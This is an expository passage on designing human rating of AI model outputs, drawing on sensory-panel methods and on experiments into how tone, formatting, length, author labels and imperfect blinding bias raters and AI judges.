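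Assessor 2 is consistent but gives every soup much the same score. Assessor 3's average scores are close to Assessor 1's, but the two scores for each soup are six or seven points apart, so the differences between soups could easily be due to chance. Assessors 2 and 3 both have a low F ratio, so the leader has to look at the repeated scores to see which problem an assessor has. Assessor 4 has the same high ratio as Assessor 1 but puts the soups in the opposite order, perhaps after misreading the scale.

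The leader then analyses the whole panel. The method that Lawless describes divides the variation between the soups' average scores by a measure of how much the assessors disagree about the differences between soups. For these four assessors, the ratio is 0.3, and it must exceed about 5.1 to be significant. If Assessor 4 had not reversed the scale and nothing else changed, the ratio would be 11. One assessor who consistently reverses the scale can therefore hide a difference that the panel would otherwise have found.

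As with raters of text, agreement among assessors can't reveal a bias they all share. ISO defines an assessor's bias as a tendency to score above or below the true value or, if that is unknown, the panel's average. If colour led all four assessors to overrate the darker soup, none of them would stand out from that average. To detect the error, the leader would need to serve a soup of known salt content with the misleading colour. Serving the same reference sample over several months can also reveal panel drift, a gradual change in where the panel places that sample on the scale.

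Many published studies don't report such checks. Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues examined 179 panels in *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* (2021). About 12% of the papers reported validating the training, and 20% reported at least one measure of the panel's performance. More than 80% didn't say how long the training lasted. The reviewers excluded two specialist sensory journals, which describe their methods better, so these figures reflect wider food research rather than the best practice in the field.

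### Trained assessors, consumers and wine judges

Even an assessor who passes every test is the wrong person to ask which soup is nicest, because the training teaches people to disregard their own preferences. Assessors may also seldom eat soup at home.

Training can also make assessors notice things that consumers don't. Lawless warns that a descriptive panel can become so discriminating that the statistically significant differences it finds mean little to consumers. Djekic and colleagues cite research from 1969 to 2021 that found trained panels poor at predicting what consumers prefer. In about 15% of the papers they reviewed, trained panels still took hedonic tests, which measure how much people like a product.

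Professional experience doesn't guarantee consistency. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges received 30 glasses of wine, including three poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical glasses within a single medal category. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

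In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) suggested that a judge should score at least 0.7 on weighted kappa to be called an expert. Weighted kappa measures consistency, correcting for chance agreement and counting large discrepancies more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect consistency. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies reached 0.7.

These judges were rating overall quality, and no reference sample defines how good a gold medal wine must be. A panel trained to score saltiness may well give more repeatable scores. Hiding labels would not have solved the judges' problem, because blinding removes a source of bias but not a judge's own inconsistency. Hodgson could measure that inconsistency only because he served the same wine more than once.

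### Counterparts in text rating

Most steps in a panel study have a possible counterpart for people who rate model outputs. The table lists counterparts a team could try, but it doesn't show whether each one works with text.

| Step in a panel study | Problem it addresses | Counterpart in text rating |
|---|---|---|
| Screening with the product | Assessors who miss differences | Test raters on answers with known errors |
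| Agreed vocabulary | Different meanings for one word | Define "correct" and "complete" with examples |
| Calibration references | Shifting or crowded scores | Use example answers to fix points on the scale |
| Random codes | Expectation | Hide which model wrote each answer |
| Balanced serving order | Order and contrast | Show each answer first and second equally often |
| Masking | Stimulus error | Give the answers the same formatting |
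| Separate booths | Suggestion | Hide other raters' scores |
| One characteristic at a time | Halo effect | Rate accuracy and style in separate rounds |
| Repeated samples | Inconsistency | Show some pairs again later |

Some of these methods are harder to apply to text. People remember an answer more easily than the taste of a soup, so a rater who gives the same answer the same score twice may simply have recognised it. Calibration is also harder, because a laboratory can weigh out a 2% sugar solution but helpfulness has no comparable unit. A team could instead plant a known number of factual errors in its example answers, much as audio researchers hide deliberately degraded clips in listening tests.

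Masking may be the hardest step to copy, because a team that shortens an answer may delete a useful explanation along with the padding. Someone has to check that the shortened answer contains the same information as the original.

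## Experiments that rewrite an answer's style and hold its content fixed

A team can test whether a surface cue such as bullet points sways its raters by writing a second version of an answer that differs only in that cue and having people rate both. Comparing unrelated answers with and without bullet points wouldn't isolate their effect, because the models that use them may also be more accurate.

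### Rewriting an answer twice

Suppose a team has an answer in plain prose with a few spelling errors. It asks a language model to turn the prose into a bulleted list and change nothing else, but the model also corrects the spelling. If raters prefer the list, the team can't tell whether they liked the bullets or the corrected spelling.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes having the model turn the list back into prose and comparing the list with this new prose instead of the original. Both versions then have corrected spelling, so the spelling can't explain a preference. Reber and colleagues designed the method for reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers, but the same reasoning applies to human raters.

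If raters give the original prose 6.0 out of 10, the list 7.5 and the new prose 7.0, the two comparisons are

list − original prose = 7.5 − 6.0 = 1.5

list − new prose = 7.5 − 7.0 = 0.5

The bullets account for half a point, and changes that nobody asked for account for the other point. The team can see those changes directly by comparing the original prose with the new prose. Both should get the same score if the model altered nothing else. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of a set of answers and then changed it back, a reward model's scores did not return to their original values.

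The unwanted changes cancel out only if the model makes the same kinds of change in both directions and those changes have the same effect in both versions. Rewrites that change length probably fail the first condition, because the model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. The longer version would then contain more information even after a second rewrite.

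Human readers notice the other changes a model makes when it rewrites a text. In *CLEAR* (2025), two reviewers who did not know which version was which preferred a model's improved version of an argument 79% of the time, although they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to find a model's version of a scientific text clearer and more exciting. Those models had instructions to improve the text, so much of the preference was intended. But the raters also found the model's versions slightly more authentic, although the prompts included no direct instruction to make them so. Paraphrasing can also change how certain a claim sounds, which *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines, so a team that tries to change only the layout may also change the tone.

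Experimenters also have to show raters both versions in the same way. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), stored answers that appeared all at once had a thumbs-up share 41 percentage points lower than fresh answers that appeared gradually. An experimenter who shows a live answer beside a prepared rewrite could mistake an effect of delivery for an effect of style.

### Confident answers and missed errors

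Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used a looser method in an early experiment on tone, reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They put a hidden instruction before each prompt and had the model write a new answer, rather than editing a finished one. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive tone, another for a cautious and uncertain one, and two more for complex or simple language. Five models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions, producing 1,500 answers in all.

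One group of crowdworkers rated answer quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Because changing an answer's tone might also change the facts it states, Hosking and colleagues marked the errors in 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers with factual errors, excluding those in which the model refused the task.

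| Hidden instruction | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Hosking and colleagues found errors in about twice as many authoritative answers as cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found errors in less than a third as many authoritative answers as cautious ones. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that the authoritative tone made the models more accurate.

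The researchers told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and check both answers for seven kinds of error. The result therefore applies to hurried raters, and people with more time or knowledge might do better.

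Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict on each answer, which also lowered the crowdworkers' figures because an error that only one person spotted would usually not be counted. However, this affects every row of the table, so it doesn't explain why the gap was widest for authoritative answers.

Their own figures are uncertain because the 300 answers were spread over five conditions, leaving 60 or fewer behind each percentage. 24.6% is about 14 answers and 12.5% is about 6. Chance could explain that difference, but it is less likely to explain the gap between 24.6% and the crowdworkers' 2.2%.

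The answers also differed in content. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious answers that weren't refusals tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in its cautious mode gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of the subject and an explanation of ordinary gin instead. The experiment can be interpreted only because Hosking and colleagues checked the facts separately in each condition.

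They also found that overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Different people rated quality and style, so one person's good impression can't have raised both ratings. But the assertiveness raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive, so the 0.68 correlation doesn't show how much a confident tone raises a quality score.

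### Answers shown under the wrong prompt

In a separate study of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues tested whether one flaw lowers the marks for unrelated qualities. They sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but no more likely than the model's other answers to contain false statements or contradict itself.

The crowdworkers noticed the swap and rated the misplaced answer below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked it down for relevance and not for repetition or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, although the instructions asked them to judge each type of error separately. Hosking and colleagues suspected that people formed a bad first impression and then expected to find other faults, which would be the halo effect in reverse.

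The extra factual errors have another possible explanation. If a description of a kettle appears under a prompt about a lamp, the sentence "it holds 1.7 litres" is true of the kettle but false of the lamp, so a rater might reasonably call it an error. The self-contradictions are better evidence of a halo effect, because placing an answer under a different prompt doesn't change whether it contradicts itself.

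Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, saw similar behaviour without swapping any prompts. Their evaluators often confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But each of the three rounds changed both the tasks and the rating form, so the study can't separate their effects.

A single overall score also hid factual errors. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score and found that refusals had the largest effect and factual errors a much smaller one. People may have cared about facts but failed to notice the errors. The estimate used factual errors that crowdworkers had marked, and in the later experiment crowdworkers missed most factual errors.

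### Five cues in matched pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied the double rewrite to human raters. They tested five cues: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, GPT-4o wrote two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with more of the cue and one with less. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Online workers judged the first four cues, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions needed specialist knowledge.

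People did not favour most of the cues. Excluding ties and split votes, the majority chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, the version with more jargon in 20.9%, and the flattering version in about half. Structure was the exception, and people favoured the more structured version about as strongly as reward models did, which chose it 89.5% of the time.

Across the five cues, the average correlation between having more of the cue and being chosen was −0.12, which suggests that raters slightly dislike surface cues. But they seem to like lists. In a sample of 2,500 ordinary preference pairs that developers had used to train reward models, people chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured.

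Both can be true because −0.12 is an average over five cues and 65.5% concerns structure alone. For example, a correlation of +0.60 for structure and −0.30 for each of the other four would also average −0.12. Raters can have a strong preference for one cue even when the average is near zero, so the figure for formatting is more useful to a team that wants to control formatting.

In ordinary pairs, a structured answer may come from a better model or contain more information, and a prose answer can win despite its layout. The rewrites remove most differences other than layout, so layout can determine more of the choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggested that an isolated cue is also easier to notice.

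Jargon shows how much this can matter. In the ordinary pairs, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Technical terms in ordinary answers often suit the question and come from a writer who knows the subject. The rewrites added unnecessary ones, turning a remark about healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Raters may dislike unnecessary jargon and still overrate an expert-sounding answer when they can't judge its content.

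The instructions asked people to pay close attention to both content and formatting, which may have strengthened their preference for structure. Participants also had to justify each choice in writing, which ordinary voters don't do. Because the pairs had no known right answer, the results show what people preferred, but not whether lists led them to overlook mistakes.

### Longer explanations and expressed confidence

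Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used questions with known answers. In their main experiment, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The model's answer stayed the same, but the explanation came in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest of the three lengths gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

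People thought an answer more likely to be correct when it was worded more confidently. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a statement with no explanation. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell correct answers from wrong ones by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Long explanations made people more confident, but people scored 0.54 with them and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference between the two scores.

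These participants had little else to judge the answers by. On the multiple-choice questions, which they also answered themselves, they did about as well as the models and agreed with them 82% of the time. The people who judged trivia answers were told not to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows how length affects raters who can't check an answer, but not whether it would still matter to someone who had found the correct one.

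The result also seems to conflict with that of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose raters usually rejected the longer version. But the experiments asked different questions, and a person can find an answer tedious and still think it is probably right. Participants in the Steyvers experiment also saw each question once, with only one explanation, whereas someone who sees both versions side by side can notice that the longer one says the same thing in more words. A side-by-side test may therefore underestimate how much length influences raters who score one answer at a time.

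Changing the expressed confidence also changed some of the reasoning. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they have the same velocity. In the long, unsure version, the model suggested that the carts might not move in the same direction, so the argument was bad as well as hesitant. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a tighter design, in which experimenters changed individual words, such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", checked that the edits did not affect length, and assigned the tone at random, whether or not the text contained an error.

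Expressed confidence isn't always misleading, however. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the experimenters added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system chose where to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and these misplaced hedges made people think the turns were less likely to be correct.

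Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that people distinguished right from wrong answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. A team that gives every answer the same tone would remove useful warnings of uncertainty along with unwarranted confidence. If the team wants to measure honest uncertainty, tone is part of the answer's substance.

### Small groups that saw no difference

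*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a paper on using language models as judges, included a check with two human raters, one of whom was Soumik. They compared 30 pairs of answers. Each pair gave the same content once in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type, and once in plain prose. The raters preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five automated judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

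This is reasonable evidence that some automated judges favor markdown more than these two people did, but it is weak evidence about people in general. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a slight preference for prose or with a 70% preference for markdown. The two people agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A third volunteer chose the first response all 30 times, and Soumik excluded those answers.

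Even the top of that range is well below the preference for structure in the Bharadwaj experiment. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Soumik asked which response people would prefer to read and use. The questions also differed, and a fifth of those behind Soumik's pairs called for creative writing, where readers rarely want a list.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of text but only six raters, all computer science graduate students. The students compared 250 originals with versions that differed in wordiness and another 250 with versions that differed in emotional tone. On a scale where 3 meant the two were equivalent, the average ratings for accuracy, logic, completeness and overall quality ranged from 2.94 to 3.02. A statistical test confirmed that the averages were within 0.3 of equivalence.

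Five hundred pairs give a precise estimate of what those six students thought, but adding pairs wouldn't make the students representative of other raters. If a quarter of all raters were strongly influenced by length, a random group of six would include none of them about 18% of the time. These six weren't a random group, since they came from one field. An average near 3 can also hide opposite preferences that cancel out.

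The students checked whether the rewrites had preserved the quality of the answers, and the study is useful evidence that they had. A follow-up is less convincing as evidence about bias. Three graduate students compared answers with copies that carried an added note, for example that 96% of earlier reviewers had rated the response highly. The averages again stayed close to 3, but the students could see that the two texts were otherwise identical. Someone who saw only the copy with the note might have been more impressed.

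### Rewrites that change too much or too visibly

A matched pair can show that a cue caused a change in ratings if the rewrite changed only that cue, but related cues often change together. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the chatbot's answers were 21 words longer when the experimenters told it to tailor them to the user's context. Controlling for length could not separate the effect of length from the effect of tailoring, because the same instruction had produced both. A warmer tone did not change the length, so the tone comparison did not have this problem.

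Length is particularly hard to isolate. Soumik asked a model for expanded versions of 50 answers, and 16 came out shorter than the originals. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a claim about the hormone cortisol, in much heavier prose. A rater's choice between them might therefore reflect a dislike of the wording or a wish for the extra facts, rather than a preference about length.

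A team can catch many of these faults by counting words and having someone who knows the subject, and is not one of the raters, list the claims in each version. Reading the rewriting instructions also helps. In the appendix to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the instruction for making an answer less structured is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs did not test what they were meant to.

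A rewrite can also be unrealistic even if it preserves every fact. When a model pads a finished answer, it tends to add phrases such as "looking carefully at the passage, we can see that", which raters may quickly learn to recognise. Natural verbosity is harder to spot because it is mixed with examples, caveats and relevant background. Raters who reject artificial padding may therefore still favour long answers in ordinary work.

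Pairs with identical content can't show how often a style cue would make a rater choose a worse answer, because neither answer is worse in substance. Participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) compared answers of unequal quality, and many preferred the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or more practical. Those answers differed in several ways at once, so the study doesn't show which feature caused these choices.

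A test of length bias needs pairs in which the longer answer is better. Soumik made 25 of these by cutting thorough answers to about 40% of their length, always at the end of a sentence. The automated judges, including those that had favoured padding, chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. A team could give its human raters both kinds of pair to check whether a new guideline that makes them reject padded answers also makes them reject complete ones. Such a guideline would only replace a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones.

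## Experiments that change the stated author, and what blinding leaves visible

The effect of a stated author is easier to test than the effect of length or tone, because an experimenter can change the name above an answer without changing the answer itself. Most such experiments have labeled the text as written by either a person or an AI. There is less research on how raters respond to seeing the name or rating of a particular AI model.

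### Swapping the labels on two texts

In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau told one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They showed 556 people five pairs of passages each and asked which passage in each pair better matched the named style. One group saw no author labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared as Queneau's.

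People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Moving the human label to GPT-4's passage therefore shifted their choices by 13.7 percentage points. The same swap shifted the choices of 13 AI judges by 34.3 points.

The two labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", didn't carry equal prestige, so people may have deferred to a published author rather than to a human. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with a label that credited an award-winning AI. The shift was about as large as before, but these replications used only AI judges.

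*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested neutral labels on people. It also used the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" in three tasks. Crowdworkers chose the more readable of two encyclopedia introductions, the better of two news summaries, or the more convincing of two paragraphs on a controversial topic. The table shows how often people in both experiments chose the text that a human had actually written.

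| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 |
| Introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 |
| Persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 |

A famous name can't explain the shifts in the last three rows, which are more than twice as large as the shift in the first. The label may have had less effect on answers to Haverals and Martin's question because matching a named style is a more specific criterion than being readable or convincing.

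One of their exercises, a lipogram, fits this explanation. A lipogram avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone could check the rule by looking for the letter. GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people still chose it. When it was labelled as Queneau's, only 6 of 33 did, so the human label gave it no advantage, though the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the drop.

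### One text with one label

Showing people two labels side by side encourages them to compare the labels. The label usually has a smaller effect on how much they like a text when they see only one text with one label.

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) at first reported, in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, that disclosing AI authorship had no meaningful effect on ratings. Their longer series, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found across 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people that participants consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business puts the average drop at 6.2%, so a poem that would have earned 5 out of 7 gets about 4.7. Results varied between experiments; according to the series' *Online Appendix*, one with 2,755 people found a significant drop in enjoyment but not in creativity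 or quality.

A small experiment can easily miss an effect of this size. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a 200-word story by the AI model Claude that was attributed to a human author, to Claude or to no one. The average ratings out of 7 were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not statistically significant. The gap between the human and AI labels has a margin of error of about 0.44 points, so the result is compatible with both a 6% penalty and no penalty.

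The label did change how long readers thought the story took to write, from 148 minutes under the human label to 6 minutes under the AI label. Readers with a low opinion of AI were also less willing to recommend the story when Claude's name was on it, while readers with a high opinion showed no such difference. The effect of a label may therefore depend on who the raters are.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, obtained a more informative null result from 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by GPT-4o supporting a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support was about 1 point lower when the message was credited to an expert AI model rather than a human policy expert (95% interval: 2.9 points lower to 0.8 points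 higher). A large penalty is therefore unlikely, at least when the label presents the AI as an expert. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was.

### Labels that hide mistakes

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that a label changed how well people noticed bad reasoning. In the study, 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each person saw either one kind of label throughout or no labels.

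On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when people thought a human had written them, 2.53 when they thought an AI had, and 2.40 without a label. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. The human label thus raised ratings of fallacious comments by almost a point compared with no label, and a check that used only sound comments would have missed this effect.

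People who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, who took roughly 28 minutes. They may have trusted the author and read less carefully. In this experiment, people who saw the AI label were more critical of fallacies than people who saw the human label. But people who saw no label were at least as critical as those who saw the AI label, so the evaluator would have gained nothing by adding the AI label.

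*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports a different pattern from a smaller experiment, in which 100 people rated medical answers under randomly assigned source labels. The labels had little effect overall, but crediting a doctor raised trust in accurate AI answers and not in inaccurate ones. If that result holds up, the label would sometimes widen the gap in trust between good and bad answers. However, the result comes from a subgroup of a small study, so it is weaker evidence than the result for fallacies.

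It is also unclear whether people penalise AI or reward humans. In the fallacy experiment, the human label raised ratings, while the AI label left them close to those for unlabelled text. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same "human favoritism" in a study of advertisements, where naming the authors made the human-written ads seem better. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) compared AI-labelled with unlabelled text in a representative sample of UK adults and found a penalty for AI. Unlabelled text isn't a neutral baseline, because readers guess who wrote it. Without a label, 39% of Gallegos and colleagues' readers thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had.

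### Naming or rating the model

A team comparing two AI models needs to know how ratings change when raters learn which model is which. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people two versions of a fictional model, one with five stars for performance and one with three. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers for both. Among the 173 people who also saw energy ratings, median satisfaction was 6.00 for users of the five-star version and 5.33 for users of the three-star version. Median quality ratings were 5.33 and 5.00, respectively.

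Klesel and Messer called this a placebo effect, but the participants had chosen their own version. Participants who chose five stars over a better energy rating may already have been more enthusiastic about AI, and so would have rated either version higher. Random assignment would have ruled out this explanation. The result is only suggestive, but it resembles the effects of prices and brands on tasters. Hiding a model's name also takes almost no effort.

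### What blinded raters can still recognise

Hiding the author's name helps only if raters can't work out the author from the text, and language models have distinctive habits. Rudnicka (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six current models the same prompts and found that their use of contractions ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words. At those rates, a 300-word answer would usually have none at the low end and about nine at the high end. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program trained to identify which model wrote a text. Even among four sizes of one model, Qwen-2.5, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

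Human raters may not notice such patterns. Zhu and colleagues' crowdworkers misidentified the human text 50% of the time for introductions and persuasive paragraphs, and 43% of the time for summaries. People did better in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), where they read ten pairs of moral arguments and tried to pick the one written by a computer in each pair. About 80% of them were right on more than half the pairs, compared with the 38% expected from guessing.

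Raters recruited for their experience with language models seem to be the hardest to blind. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), frequent users of ChatGPT were highly accurate at telling AI articles from human ones, while non-experts did little better than chance.

OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI models with professionals from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, and took over an hour per comparison on average. The researchers removed the models' names from the filenames but deliberately left the style and content alone, because they wanted to judge the work as the models had produced it.

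They acknowledged that experts might still have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A text search would catch Grok's name, but em dashes and the first person are ordinary features of prose, and removing them would mean editing the outputs.

Appearance also affected the experts' preferences. They judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's, the highest share of any model tested. Claude excelled at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Some experts may have favoured Claude because they recognised it, but they may equally have liked its slides, which a client would care about too.

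### The blinding index

A team can measure how much its blinding leaks by asking raters to guess the source. Suppose 100 raters each compare an answer from a company's new model with one from its old model. After giving their verdicts, they say which answer they think came from the new model. Of these raters, 55 are right, 25 are wrong and 20 don't know. The blinding index, which comes from clinical trials, is

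(correct − wrong) / all guesses, including "don't know" = (55 − 25) / 100 = 0.30

An index of 1 means that everyone identified the source, 0 is the result expected from guessing, and −1 means that everyone was wrong. An index of 0.30 can be read as 30 out of 100 raters recognising the new model. Of the other 70, 20 said they didn't know and 50 guessed, half of them correctly, for 55 correct answers in all. The triangle test allows for lucky guesses in a similar way.

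Researchers generally accept blinding as successful at 0.30 or below, according to *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic adjustments. The value in the example is exactly 0.30. With 100 raters, the 95% margin of error is about 0.17, so the true value could easily be 0.15 or 0.45.

The threshold is a convention, and a leak of 0.30 may matter in a close comparison. Correct labels moved choices by 7.5 points in Haverals and Martin's experiment and by 16 points for Zhu and colleagues' introductions. If recognising an author has the same effect as reading a label, and three raters in ten recognise the author, the result would move by about 2 to 5 points. This estimate is rough because those labels distinguished humans from AI rather than one model from another.

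The wording of the question affects the index. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* points out that people choose "don't know" more often if told to do so unless they are quite sure. In the example, such an instruction might produce 33 correct guesses, 15 wrong ones and 52 "don't know" answers. The index would fall to 0.18, although the ratio of correct to wrong guesses is the same as before. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* adds that some people may say "don't know" only to appear balanced. A team comparing two rounds of rating has to use the same wording in both.

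The question also needs exactly two possible sources. If raters chose among five models, random guesses would be right one time in five and give an index of −0.6 instead of 0. When raters see one answer at a time, the team should calculate the index separately for each source. Raters who assume an AI wrote everything would score 1 on the AI texts and −1 on the human ones, which shows a guessing habit rather than an ability to tell the two apart.

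Raters should guess who wrote each answer only after they have finished rating. Zhu and colleagues asked for the guess first, which may have made people think about authorship while they were choosing. Even a late guess can be misleading, because a rater who found one answer better may assume it came from the newer model. Asking raters to explain their guesses helps distinguish those based on style ("it uses a lot of em dashes") from those based on quality ("it was more accurate").

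An index near zero doesn't prove that raters ignored the source. An AI wrote all of Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled messages, and the index for them would be (31 − 39) / 100, or −0.08, yet 70% of the readers had a belief about the author. The index also doesn't detect a preference for a style that raters don't connect with any model. Every AI judge in Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues' *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) still favoured its own model's answers when names were hidden, and revealing the names slightly weakened the preference.

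### Masking the text

If raters recognise the models too often, or if style is influencing their judgement of accuracy, the team can mask the answers, most simply by converting them to plain text without headings, bold type or bullet points. SciArena, a voting site for answers to scientific questions, has a similar rule. Plain text hides layout but not word choice, tone or length.

The conversion can also damage the answers. A table of prices may turn into a string of numbers, and an indented list may lose the indents that showed which point belonged under which. This puts the model that relied most on formatting at the greatest disadvantage, even if users would have found its original answer the easiest to read. A team can avoid the damage by asking the models to write plain text from the start, but they may then write different answers. Khan (2026) tried this with AI judges in *A Consensus-Based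 Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*. He also encouraged the models to be concise and removed stylistic markers where possible, and he acknowledged that this standardisation could be a source of bias.

A shared template gives every answer the same fields, such as a conclusion, reasons, sources and doubts, so the answers match in order as well as layout. However, a field for doubts prompts a model to mention uncertainty it would otherwise have left out, so the template improves some answers more than others. The template may also lack a field for challenging a mistaken question, which some models would otherwise have done.

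Large files need another approach. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused GDPval's tasks with an AI judge and ran every file through the same program to extract the content and make images of the pages. This hides differences between file types and removes identifying information. The images presumably still show the layout, which keeps the task realistic but may leave a house style visible.

Length limits control a cue that templates do not. Zhu and colleagues asked their models to match the length of the human texts, and the models came fairly close on introductions (an average of 66 words, against 71 for humans) and persuasive paragraphs (231 against 256). The AI summaries were still about a fifth longer than the human ones, at 44 words against 36. People guessed the source best on summaries, although nothing shows that length was the reason. A strict limit would have removed the difference in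 length, but it also tests how well a model chooses what to leave out, and it can remove a useful explanation, such as the rule about centuries in the February example.

The most thorough method is to have one language model rewrite all the answers in the same style. This can remove contractions, em dashes and first-person phrasing together, but it is also the method most likely to change the content. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models shifted the meaning of people's essays even when instructed only to correct the grammar. It also cites a study in which rewriting by models reduced variation in text complexity by 21% to 50%. A team wants to hide some of that variation, but some of it may distinguish clear explanations from confusing ones.

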